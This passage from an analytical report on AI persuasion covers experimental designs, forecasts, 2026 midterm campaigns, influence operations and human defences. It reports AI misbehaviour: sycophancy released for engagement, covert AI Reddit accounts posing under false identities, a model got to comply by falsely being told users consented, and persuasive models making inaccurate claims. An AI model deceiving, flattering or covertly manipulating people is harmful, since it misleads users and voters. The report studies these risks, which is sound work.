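For some participants, the researchers would give the AI persuader a stranger's history instead of the participant's own. This would show whether any benefit came from knowing the individual or just from the extra text and the instruction to tailor. Everyone would use the same unfamiliar chat window, so that trust in their usual assistant could not explain the result. In half of the histories, the researchers would need to remove anything the person had said about the policy. Otherwise, the AI might succeed only because it knew the person's existing opinion, which it could have learned by asking.

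The experiment would have to be large. If ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's first answers, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point advantage. They would need about 6,300 in each group to detect a 1-point advantage. By comparison, Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of their four main conditions.

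If giving the AI a person's own history made it several points more persuasive than both the best generic version and a version given a stranger's history, that would be good evidence that deep personalisation works. If it made no difference, either people do not differ enough in what persuades them or the model failed to infer how they differ.

To tell these apart, the researchers could have each participant discuss perhaps 20 policies over several weeks, with the AI randomly using statistics on some, personal stories on others and moral appeals on the rest. If the same people kept responding best to the same kind of appeal, a better model could exploit those stable differences. If they didn't, knowing someone's general psychology would help little in choosing between these kinds of appeal. A model might still find the one fact that matters to a particular person on a particular issue, such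 as Carol's son's asthma when the issue is the driving charge. The comparison between her own history and a stranger's would test that better.

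## Whether persuasion would become superhuman early

Altman claims that AI will persuade better than the best humans well before it outperforms the best humans across most intellectual work, but he didn't say how long before. Barnes had specified at least a year, but she was comparing persuasion with long-range planning, not with intellectual work in general.

The claim doesn't imply that superhuman persuasion is near. If AI took until 2080 to master most intellectual work, superhuman persuasion could arrive in 2070 and still be early in this sense. Altman would also be right if AI became superhuman at mathematics and programming first, as long as persuasion came before most other work.

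Whether he is right depends on which version of superhuman persuasion he meant. AI has already achieved the bounded version in text chat, and few people would say it beats the best humans across most intellectual work, so on that version he was right that persuasion would come first. But this is not very informative, because it is normal for some narrow skill to come early. Computers beat the best chess players in the 1990s, long before they could write a competent letter.

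The broad version is less likely to come early, because persuading people in every setting overlaps with so much other intellectual work. A negotiator has to understand the deal, and a political organiser has to plan for years. The unlimited version, if possible at all, would presumably come later still. The main dispute is therefore about the broad version.

The trusted-adviser argument gives Altman little support here. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which AI outperforms humans at every remote-work task and makes AI research a hundred times faster. The AI in that scenario is persuasive because it has been right about so many things, so this kind of influence would arrive with general ability rather than before it. An assistant might earn the same trust earlier in a single field, such as health, but that would be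 another bounded case.

### Reasons to expect it early

Language models learn from an enormous record of people trying to persuade each other, including speeches, advertisements, court arguments and online quarrels. This record helps them imitate human persuaders but is less useful for surpassing them, because it rarely shows whose mind changed. The text of a lawyer's closing speech, for example, may not reveal whether the lawyer won the case.

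Some records do include a result. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a project that selected 1.57 million pairs from 180 million promotional tweets. In each pair, the same author had posted two similar tweets close together, and one had received far more likes. The researchers had one model explain the differences and trained a smaller model on the explanations. By their measure, the smaller model became better than GPT-4 at making text persuasive. But liking a tweet takes almost no effort, and people often like what they already agree with.

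Companies also train models on human approval, which rewards the models for pleasing people. The Decoder reports that OpenAI knew GPT-4o was sycophantic and released it anyway because it increased engagement. When the company later held a question-and-answer session about a newer model, users who missed GPT-4o took it over. That attachment is a kind of influence, and a company can produce it without trying to make a model persuasive.

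Training a model to win approval doesn't necessarily make it persuasive, because it can please people by agreeing with them rather than changing their minds. It might even learn to drop an argument as soon as the user seems annoyed. Approval training is therefore a better reason to expect AI to become superhuman early at building relationships than at winning arguments.

Another reason to expect superhuman persuasion early is that human psychology barely changes. An appeal to fear or pride that worked on people in 1950 will probably work on their grandchildren, whereas a software flaw disappears once somebody fixes it. Old lessons about persuasion therefore stay useful, which makes it easier to learn. However, mathematics changes even less, so this is no reason to expect superhuman persuasion before superhuman mathematics. Effective tactics also change faster than human nature does. The kinds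 of advertisement that had worked for campaigns in 2018 often failed in 2020.

Finally, an AI can persuade people without being right, whereas it can't design a sound bridge without calculating the loads correctly. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, counters in *Language models are persuasive* that evidence and argument do most of the persuading, which he considers good news for human rationality. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes his point that what people will believe ultimately depends on what someone can reasonably claim. If so, an AI can't become much more persuasive than its knowledge allows.

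The experiments support him only in part. The conversations about conspiracy theories were much less persuasive without facts, but the facts may not need to be true. In the contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasive effects better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). It seems to be enough for a claim to sound right to someone who can't check it during the conversation. That is an easier standard than truth, and AI could meet it early. Claims that only sound right would be less effective against a professional negotiator with a week to check the figures, and the broad version includes negotiators.

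### Feedback from people

The best reason to doubt that persuasion would become superhuman before other abilities is that people are a poor source of feedback for training. A developer can train a model on mathematics by giving it problems with known answers, or by having a program check its proofs, and rewarding the attempts that succeed. With code, a computer can run it to see whether it works. These checks are inexpensive and usually fast, and they give nearly the same result every time, so a model can make millions of attempts without anyone watching.

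A model can only practise persuasion on someone whose mind might change. Hackenburg and colleagues took seven months to collect about 19,000 conversations. They paid participants £12 an hour, which came to about £2.80 per conversation before other expenses.

A single conversation also provides very little information about how persuasive a model is, whereas a proof checker can tell whether a proof is correct from one attempt. If ratings varied as much as in the proposed test of deep personalisation, a developer would need about 6,300 conversations with each of two versions of a model to detect a 1-point difference between them. Those 12,600 conversations would take nearly 3,000 hours of participants' time and cost about £35,000.

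Still, £35,000 is very little to a large AI company. At the same rate, a million conversations would cost £2.8 million, and the $100 million that Barnes imagined someone spending would pay for more than 20 million conversations. A determined company or government could afford this even if a university might not.

Delayed feedback is harder to overcome by spending more. Most of AI's effect on policy views disappeared within months, so a model trained on people's immediate ratings would mostly learn to produce changes that fade. A developer who wanted lasting changes would have to wait months to find out which conversations had caused them.

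Ordinary training also gives a model little practice at changing real people's minds. The model learns about people from text and from ratings of its replies. This may teach it to predict what a retired teacher thinks about taxes, but not how she would react to a particular story. Human persuaders learn that by telling people stories and watching how they react.

AI companies can practise persuasion in a way nobody else can, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Some users say that a chatbot has changed their mind, and a developer could train on those conversations. It could also give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users and compare the results. But users who say they changed their mind may have been unusually open to persuasion, or just polite, and others will change their mind without mentioning it. To tell who had changed their mind, the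 developer would usually have to ask people what they believed beforehand.

A model could instead practise on a substitute for people, such as another AI. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, note that persuasion is hard to evaluate because its effectiveness varies greatly from one subject to another. They propose a cheaper method that applies the theory behind the example of the judge and the prosecutor to existing data on people persuading each other. Such methods could make feedback fast again. The danger is that a model trained for long enough against a substitute will learn to exploit its errors, just as a campaign that trusts a simulated audience will pick the messages that audience overrates. The developer would have to keep checking the results on real people, which would bring back much of the delay.

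People may also be harder to beat at persuasion than at mathematics. If natural selection has already found most of what works in persuasion, the best persuaders are close to the limit of what is possible. The best mathematicians are probably much further from the limit in their field, because advanced mathematics is only a few thousand years old. This is speculative, but if it is true, AI would have to get closer to the limit to surpass the best humans at persuasion than to surpass them at mathematics.

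### Whether general progress makes AI persuasive

These problems with feedback would matter little if AI became more persuasive as a by-product of getting better at other things. It is an open question whether progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to tasks that are hard to grade.

Early evidence suggested that bigger models would be more persuasive. In an Anthropic study published in April 2024, nearly 4,000 people read arguments on 28 topics. Tom's Guide's *Claude 3 AI is almost as good as a human at persuading* reports that larger and newer versions of Claude were more persuasive, and that the largest, Claude 3 Opus, was not significantly worse than the human writers.

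In the later and much larger experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, AI's effect grew by only 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. At that rate, doubling the effect from 13 points to 26 would take about eight tenfold increases, or a hundred million times as much computation. The trend is unreliable that far beyond the data, but it suggests that a developer would need to do more than scale up its models. Targeted post-training has made models better at mathematics and might also make them more persuasive, but in these experiments it did little for the most advanced models.

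The contests with human experts are the best evidence that general progress in AI carries over to persuasion. The AI persuaders were commercial models that researchers had instructed, but not trained, to persuade, and they still beat champion debaters. Techdirt attributes their advantage to wide knowledge and speed, and expects AI to become more persuasive because both keep improving. That seems too simple, since even faster replies would add almost nothing, and the AI only tied with the debaters when it was held to their pace. So far, knowledge and fluency seem to have carried over, but there is less sign that AI is better than people at judging what to say to a particular person.

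A direct test would compare how persuasive the same model is before and after training on mathematics and code, with message length and delay held equal. If it changed people's minds more after the training, progress on checkable tasks would be carrying over to persuasion, and superhuman persuasion might come early even if nobody trained for it. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison.

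Developers might also choose not to train persuasive models. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use them and the measured changes in opinion to train a persuader. Companies differ in what they allow. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether new models would argue for things like radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never did, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

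Models' refusals to argue for terrorism are only weak evidence that companies would avoid persuasion training altogether, because a model that refuses can be just as good at selling holidays. There is a lot of money in advertising and sales, and one willing developer would be enough for persuasion to become superhuman early. Restraint could delay superhuman persuasion, but probably not for long if training for it turned out to be easy.

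### The record to late 2026

AI has improved very quickly at mathematics. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it was no longer hard enough to distinguish the best models. If a developer had trained an AI to persuade by measuring people's opinions ten months after each conversation, those 14 months would have been long enough for only one round of feedback.

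Progress in hacking has also been fast. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the same model was its first to reach Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its system for tracking severe risks. In hacking, as in mathematics, a computer can often check whether an attempt worked. AI's record in persuasion is much narrower, since it has beaten experts only in text conversations with strangers about policies or small donations.

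This fits the feedback argument, but the comparison is less fair than it looks. FrontierMath is a bounded task, because a mathematician also has to decide which problems are worth solving. If we compare only bounded tasks, AI passed human experts at persuasion at roughly the same time as it mastered the hardest benchmark problems. Companies also look harder for dangerous cyber skills than for dangerous persuasion skills. OpenAI no longer grades persuasion, so it could have a model at its old "country-wide change agent" level without reporting it.

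Rapid progress in mathematics does not refute Altman either, because he compared persuasion with general ability. Poor feedback slows progress on persuasion, but also on much of the other work that AI would have to master, such as managing people or planning a company's ten-year strategy. Persuasion may even be one of the easier of these tasks to grade, since a researcher can at least ask people what they think after a conversation but cannot quickly grade a ten-year strategy.

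Broad superhuman persuasion might therefore arrive a little before or after general ability. The evidence gives no strong reason to expect a long gap either way, so the "well before" in Altman's post looks doubtful for anything beyond bounded tasks.

### Forecasts with dates

No public forecast seems to give both a date and clear resolution criteria for AI persuading better than the best humans. The closest is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025), about whether OpenAI would report a model at or above its "High" level of persuasion by the end of 2025. Ten people gave this a 41 per cent chance in February 2025, and eight people gave it 40 per cent in another Metaculus listing of the same question.

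These forecasts are little help in estimating when AI persuasion would become superhuman. "High" was one level below the one OpenAI called superhuman, and very few people took part. The question also depended on OpenAI continuing to grade persuasion, which it stopped doing, so a "no" could simply reflect the lack of grading. *AI Companion Piece* (Zvi, 2025), a blog post from that July, was already arguing that such a framework should include persuasion.

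An older Metaculus question, *When will AI out-perform humans on argument reasoning tasks?* (2020), had 67 forecasters. In early 2025, their median answer was March 2026, and they gave a 14 per cent chance that it would happen after 2029. But an AI can reason well about arguments without being able to change anyone's mind.

Other predictions are too vague to score. Twyman, in *Super Persuasion by 4th Quarter 2027*, a personal newsletter, expects leading models to rival or exceed the most persuasive people on earth by that date, but doesn't say how anyone could tell whether they had. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026), Musk predicted in October 2026 that super-persuasive superintelligences would overwhelm many people, perhaps including him. He gave no date or evidence, and since he was talking about superintelligence, his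 prediction doesn't support the idea that AI would become superhuman at persuasion first.

A more useful forecast would specify whom the AI must outperform, at what task and by when. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, a randomised trial will show an AI raising more in monthly donations by telephone than a large charity's ten best fundraisers. The people called would be free to hang up, and the trial would count donations after a year.

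## From persuasion in experiments to influence in the world

An AI could persuade people better than any human in experiments and still change few votes or purchases outside them, because researchers make persuasion easier. They find the participants, pay them to stay, keep rival messages away and measure the result within minutes. A campaign has to do these things itself, and it loses people at every step.

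### The steps from an effect to real influence

Suppose that 2 per cent of a population talks to a persuasive AI, and that each conversation works as well as those in the contests with human experts, where AI moved people by 12.9 points. The average shift across the whole population is

0.02 × 12.9 ≈ 0.26 points.

Months later, when the effect on each person has fallen to 1.9 points, the average shift is

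0.02 × 1.9 ≈ 0.04 points.

These are points on a scale of agreement, and the effect on votes will be even smaller. Someone whose support for a congestion charge rises from 30 to 43 still opposes it, and may care more about hospitals when choosing a candidate.

Tiny shifts in votes can occasionally decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. Al Gore would have won if 0.04 per cent of the state's voters, about 2,400 people, had switched to him from Bush. But few elections are that close, and a campaign rarely knows in advance which ones will be.

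Campaigns probably lose the most people at the first step, getting them to talk at all. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. The table applies these rates to a million voters, on the generous assumption that a text exchange is as persuasive as a conversation in an experiment.

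| Who moves by the full 12.9 points | People per million targeted | Average shift at first (points) | Average shift months later (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who replies | 17,000 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Only people engaged for an hour or more | 1,700 to 3,400 | 0.02 to 0.04 | Less than 0.01 |

The true figure might lie between the two rows, because people who leave early can still change their minds a little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a single written message was about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation. But those participants had agreed to read the message, whereas a voter may only glance at one.

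Rival messages reduce the effect further. If the other side has an equally persuasive AI and talks to 1 per cent of the population, the average shift in the first example falls from 0.26 points to 0.13. If it talks to 2 per cent, as the first side does, the shift disappears. A campaign can limit how much the effect fades by talking to people just before they vote, but its rivals will be busiest then too.

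The last step, from attitude to action, is the hardest to quantify, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that effects on attitudes poorly predict effects on behaviour. A campaign therefore can't estimate votes by reducing an attitude effect by a fixed percentage, and has to measure the action it wants directly.

### The sceptical case

Between September and November 2026, three writers argued that AI's success at persuasion in experiments has not given it much influence in the world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is the easy part. He says that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is even harder.

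Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that it costs $48 to $75 to persuade one voter with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. For the same money, a campaign using AI could therefore persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many. That would be useful to a campaign, but the saving is modest given that a language model writes arguments almost for free. Most of the remaining cost presumably comes from getting voters to listen, which better arguments do little to reduce.

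An earlier article, Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, compares current fears with those about Cambridge Analytica, the data firm that worked on political campaigns in 2016. Later research largely debunked the widespread belief that the firm had swayed elections by matching messages to personal data. Simon adds that people are sceptical of political messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

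Research on campaigning supports him. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds when they contacted people long before an election, but the effect had faded by the time people voted. The advertising study by Hewitt and colleagues assumed that effects on real voters are about a hundredth of those in surveys. If the effects of AI conversations shrank as much, 12.9 points would become 0.13, before allowing for how few people take part. Making that allowance in full would push the estimate too low, because some of the shrinkage in advertising already comes from people not watching, so their inattention would be counted twice.

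Linch trusts his impression that AI has little influence on the world more than he trusts the experiments. He thinks the donation result in particular sounds more impressive than it is, because only fractions of a pound were at stake. But he also suspects that experiments don't bring out the full persuasive skill of the latest models.

Tadepalli relies heavily on evidence from outside the laboratory. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, and many badly want to change minds. If the models were as powerful as the experiments suggest, he argues, somebody should be getting visible results. He finds none in the midterms, in foreign influence operations or among the automated accounts on social media. He explains this by describing experiments as "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly,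 and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. A human canvasser, by contrast, may have only a few seconds of someone's attention.

This is a strong argument against expecting AI to move whole electorates at will. The low reply rate is also direct evidence against the broad version of superhuman persuasion, but not against the bounded version, which can be limited to people who are already listening.

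### What the midterms can show

Campaigns used AI in the 2026 midterms. Before the vote, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported that researchers and journalists had identified more than 200 commercials made with it. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that spending on such advertisements came to at least $187 million, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

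The strategists NHPR interviewed were unimpressed by AI advertisements. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, could not think of a memorable one, though he thought they were useful for reinforcing a campaign's themes. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, said that many were too absurd to work. In one, a Michigan Senate candidate and his allies hid inside a Trojan horse with a banner denying that they were communists. One voter took the use of AI as a sign that the campaign did not care what it was saying.

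We can learn little from these advertisements about whether AI argues well. AI produced the pictures, but campaigns generally chose the message, and viewers could not ask questions or raise doubts. The experiments in which AI beat human experts tested long conversations full of facts. Chatbots could therefore be quite persuasive even if these advertisements persuaded no one.

Election results are also poor evidence of whether advertising works, because so much else affects them. When Ken Paxton ran for the Senate in Texas, his supporters put out an AI advertisement that showed his Republican opponent dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won the primary. His campaign and its supporters then made several AI advertisements about his Democratic opponent, and Paxton lost the general election. These results don't show that AI advertisements work in primaries and fail in general elections.

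Tadepalli's most interesting evidence comes from the polls. He argues that if AI had changed many minds late in the campaign, the party that used it most should have done better than the polls predicted. In fact, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But the shift in the example above was 0.26 points, about a fifteenth of that error. Even if AI had persuaded people as well as it does in experiments, the effect would have been too small to detect in these results. The polls also included anyone who had changed their mind before being polled. At most, the result is evidence against AI having moved the electorate by several points.

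Text-message canvassing is much closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. They can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, used one though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI". He said that using it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

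A vendor told CBS News that its system had sent over 3 million texts and held 35,000 conversations. If each text went to a different person, about 1.2 per cent of recipients had a conversation with the system, which is close to the reply rate that Tadepalli cites. But the company has an interest in reporting impressive totals, and neither number measures whether anyone changed their mind. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the industry expect chatbots that answer voters' questions and collect their concerns to be revolutionary, while others think political texts are annoying and that AI won't help.

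### Influence operations

Foreign governments and their contractors have also used language models. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, from 2024, which described five operations that used its models. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that lead to a policy response or violence. None scored above 2. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

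These operations, like most campaigns, failed at the first step, which is reaching a real audience. Their results therefore provide almost no evidence of how persuasive the models would have been with one. The report is also over two years old, and OpenAI could describe only the operations it had caught. An operation that ran a language model on its own computers would not have appeared in the company's records.

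Newer evidence is consistent with this but inconclusive. Tadepalli mentions that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. He doubts they convinced anybody, but he has no measurement of their effect. AISI says there is little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. It also says nobody yet knows to what extent people will hold long, fact-filled conversations with an AI when no one is paying them.

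### Experiments on real elections and purchases

The best evidence that AI can influence voters comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., Nature, 2025). Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Unlike a debate about an obscure policy, these conversations concerned a choice that participants were about to make and were hearing both sides of every day.

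In the United States, the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved people who opposed its candidate by around 10 points. The effects were plausibly smaller in the United States because Americans already knew a great deal about both candidates, and many had settled views of Trump in particular. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, as they did in the policy experiments, but those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

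Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying that a conversation with the chatbot lasted about six minutes on average and had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. This comparison applies only to people who take part. If an advertisement moves viewers by 1 point and reaches 40 per cent of voters, it shifts the electorate by 0.4 points on average. A conversation that moves people by 4 points but reaches only 2 per cent of voters would shift it by 0.08 points. To match the advertisement, the chatbot would have to talk to 10 per cent of voters.

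AI may influence shopping more easily than politics, because most of the steps between persuasion and action disappear. A customer who asks an assistant for a book has started the conversation and wants an answer. No rival salesperson interrupts, and the customer can buy the book before the effect fades. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* found a strong effect on book choices, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that an assistant could sell someone a house or an unsuitable pension. If the sceptics are right that attention is the main obstacle, commercial influence should appear well before political influence.

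### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The closest thing to a field test of covert AI persuasion seriously breached research ethics. Starting in late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view, so the forum keeps a public record of successful persuasion. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months. Some comments drew on a second model's guesses about a user's age, sex, politics and other characteristics, based on the user's posting history.

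No one on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The accounts also used false identities. Linch lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data. The moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

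According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. Linch reports that the accounts reached the 98th percentile of users. He contrasts this with OpenAI's tests, in which paid raters put GPT-4o's arguments at around the 78th percentile of human ones, and suggests tests run under ethical rules may understate what the models can do. He thinks the experiment was more realistic because it was unethical, since people who use AI for fraud or to seize power will lie too.

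He has a point, but the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's raters judged the quality of arguments written by a model, whereas the Reddit users were responding partly to invented life stories. A human who claimed to be a trauma counsellor might also have done better than one who didn't. The comparison with human comments was not randomised, and no journal has reviewed the study. Most importantly, although the users were not paid and had not consented, unlike the usual experimental subjects, they were still an unusually receptive audience. The forum attracts people who want to hear opposing arguments, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta.

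The experiment is stronger evidence about detection. According to the draft, no user said they suspected that an AI had written the comments, even though people on the forum read arguments closely and moderators enforce a ban on bots. Outsiders learned of the experiment because the researchers disclosed it, which an intelligence agency would not do.

### When people start the conversation

Campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to their chatbots, but voters increasingly consult chatbots on their own. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The article cites a Pew Research Center finding that about half of American adults use chatbots and that 42 per cent of those users search for information with them, which works out to about a fifth of all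 adults.

Most of those searches have nothing to do with politics. But if a fifth of adults asked a chatbot about an election, and it moved them by one point, the average shift across all adults would be 0.2 points. That is nearly as large as the shift from a persuasive campaign that talked to 2 per cent of people. It could also be harder to counter, because a popular chatbot with a slight bias would push all its users the same way, and a rival campaign might not know about the bias.

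Whether chatbots have such an effect is unclear. ChatGPT told Johnson that it should not try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, and it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University, whom NPR also interviewed, worries that chatbots select information that fits the way a person already leans. If so, they would make people more confident without changing many votes.

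Candidates have begun trying to influence what chatbots say about them. Marketplace describes a system called CampSight, which tracks what chatbots tell people about a candidate. One user, who was running for the board of a transit district near Denver, found that chatbots didn't recognise the race as real. He posted a profile on the election website Ballotpedia and got his opponents to do the same, so that the race would be listed. The head of the team behind CampSight says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over such answers, but he is describing his own product. The transit race was a minor one that chatbots didn't recognise, so the example doesn't show that a presidential candidate could change what chatbots say.

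Chatbots can also affect elections without persuading anyone. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots on real voters' questions. In October 2026, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could lead someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic, whose Claude was among the least accurate on these questions, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive in the version tested, but the researchers said they had compared it with the public version and found similar results. A voter who believes a wrong deadline can miss the chance to vote even if the chatbot is not especially persuasive, so this kind of harm would not be evidence of superhuman persuasion.

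### Why so little influence has shown up

The simplest explanation for the lack of visible influence is that the effects are weak. AI may change minds much less when people have something at stake, or it may work well but only on the few who talk to it. A trial among voters who reply to a campaign's texts would find an effect far below 12.9 points if conversations are weak outside experiments, and a substantial effect if the main problem is reach. In the second case, campaigns would gain little from better arguments until they found a way to start more conversations. The American election results suggest that both explanations are partly true, since AI moved voters there much less than it moved people on policy.

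Slow adoption might also explain it. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that spending was more than 3,000 times as high as in the 2024 cycle. So campaigns were not slow to adopt AI advertising, though the comparison implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000, and even modest spending would be a large increase on that. AI canvassing, however, is still experimental. If slow adoption is the reason, campaigns that test their chatbots should already be finding that they work, and results should improve as other campaigns copy them. Steinhauser expects AI advertisements to be as good as any other by 2028, and to target individuals by their online behaviour. Such targeting would help less than he seems to think if personalisation adds as little as it has in experiments.

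Refusals by AI models would explain the missing influence if persuaders wanted to use AI but the models wouldn't comply. If so, persuaders who use open models or the more permissive companies' products should gain influence first, and that influence should grow as open models improve. Refusals may matter for some illegal operations, but they don't explain the midterms well. Campaigns openly used chatbots to canvass voters, and the standard version of GPT-4o almost never refused to promote conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. The Zurich researchers got their model to comply partly by falsely telling it that the users had given informed consent.

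Finally, AI might be having effects that nobody has detected. If so, careful trials should find influence where election results show none, and leaks and confessions should reveal more covert operations. This is quite plausible for small effects, because few campaigns could afford a survey large enough to detect them. Suppose a campaign texted a random half of its voters and then surveyed both halves. If views varied as much as in the proposed test of deep personalisation, the campaign would need answers from about 130,000 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.22 points.

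A much cheaper test would be to wait until voters reply, then randomly give some of them a persuasive conversation and others a neutral one. About 250 people in each group would be enough to detect a 5-point effect. A campaign that texted a million voters and got 17,000 replies could easily do this if enough of those who replied answered a survey afterwards. No campaign seems to have published such a trial. Some may have run one privately, and a campaign that found a large effect would have good reason to keep it secret until after the next election.

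But undetected effects can't be very large. If a persuader could move most people by 10 points at will, the effect would be obvious without a sensitive survey, and rivals would notice that they were losing supporters. The evidence from 2026 therefore counts heavily against present systems having the unlimited kind of persuasive power. It is much weaker evidence about whether they out-argue people in the conversations that do take place.

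For campaigns, low reach seems to explain most of what happened, and slow adoption of canvassing chatbots probably explains a smaller part. The 2028 US presidential election will help to separate the two. If only about 2 per cent of voters reply to AI texts then, after campaigns have had two more years to practise, slow adoption will be a much less convincing explanation.

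## What human defences consist of and how well they work

A persuasive AI can change someone's mind only if its developer lets it try, it reaches the person, and the person accepts its claims. Defences can work at each of these points, and they fall into four layers:

- The individual's own judgement has to reject bad claims without rejecting good ones.
- Warnings and training have to put people on guard at the right moment.
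- Limits on access and identity, set by platforms and institutions, have to keep unwanted persuaders away, or stop one persuaded person from doing much damage.
- Restraints built into AI systems have to make a model refuse harmful persuasion even when someone asks for it.

An AI assistant that checks claims for the user could become a fifth layer of defence, if it can recognise manipulation reliably and keeps acting in the user's interest.

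Layers of defence can multiply each other's effect. If limits on access halved the number of people an AI reached, and a warning halved its effect on each of them, its total influence would fall by three-quarters. But one persuader may escape several layers at once. A fraudster who runs an open model on his own computer can remove its refusals, leave off any label the law requires and hide his aims.

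### Epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber and six colleagues gave the individual's defences their usual name in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They start from the fact that people learn most of what they know from others, who sometimes gain by misleading them. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. People still listen to each other, so they presumably filter what they hear. They check the speaker, for example for competence and good intentions, and they check the claim, mainly for whether it fits what they already believe. A good argument can still persuade them of a claim that doesn't fit, because they can judge reasons even from someone they don't trust.

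Hugo Mercier, one of the seven, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that these checks work better than most people suppose. He thinks people more often reject things they should believe than believe things they should reject. During the Korean War, Chinese captors put thousands of American prisoners through political indoctrination, and only 21 refused to go home. Nazi radio propaganda increased hostility to Jews mainly in places that were already antisemitic. Many false beliefs also have little effect on behaviour. In 2016, a rumour spread that a Washington pizza restaurant was hiding abused children. One believer turned up with a rifle, but others only left the restaurant bad reviews, a weak response for anyone sure that children were being held there.

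Most of the failed persuaders Mercier describes broadcast to crowds or made threats. He accepts that people often change their minds when someone answers their objections with good reasons, which is what a chatbot does, so AI's success in conversation is compatible with his theory. But many of the reasons a chatbot gives rest on facts the listener can't check.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests with human experts, people were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which means that inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in people's suspicions. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

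A false statistic about rents looks much like a true one to someone who knows neither, and participants had little reason to look anything up, so the result doesn't show that people will believe anything. They would probably have been better at judging claims about their own street or job. But political persuasion includes many claims that voters can't check from experience, so the result is especially worrying for politics.

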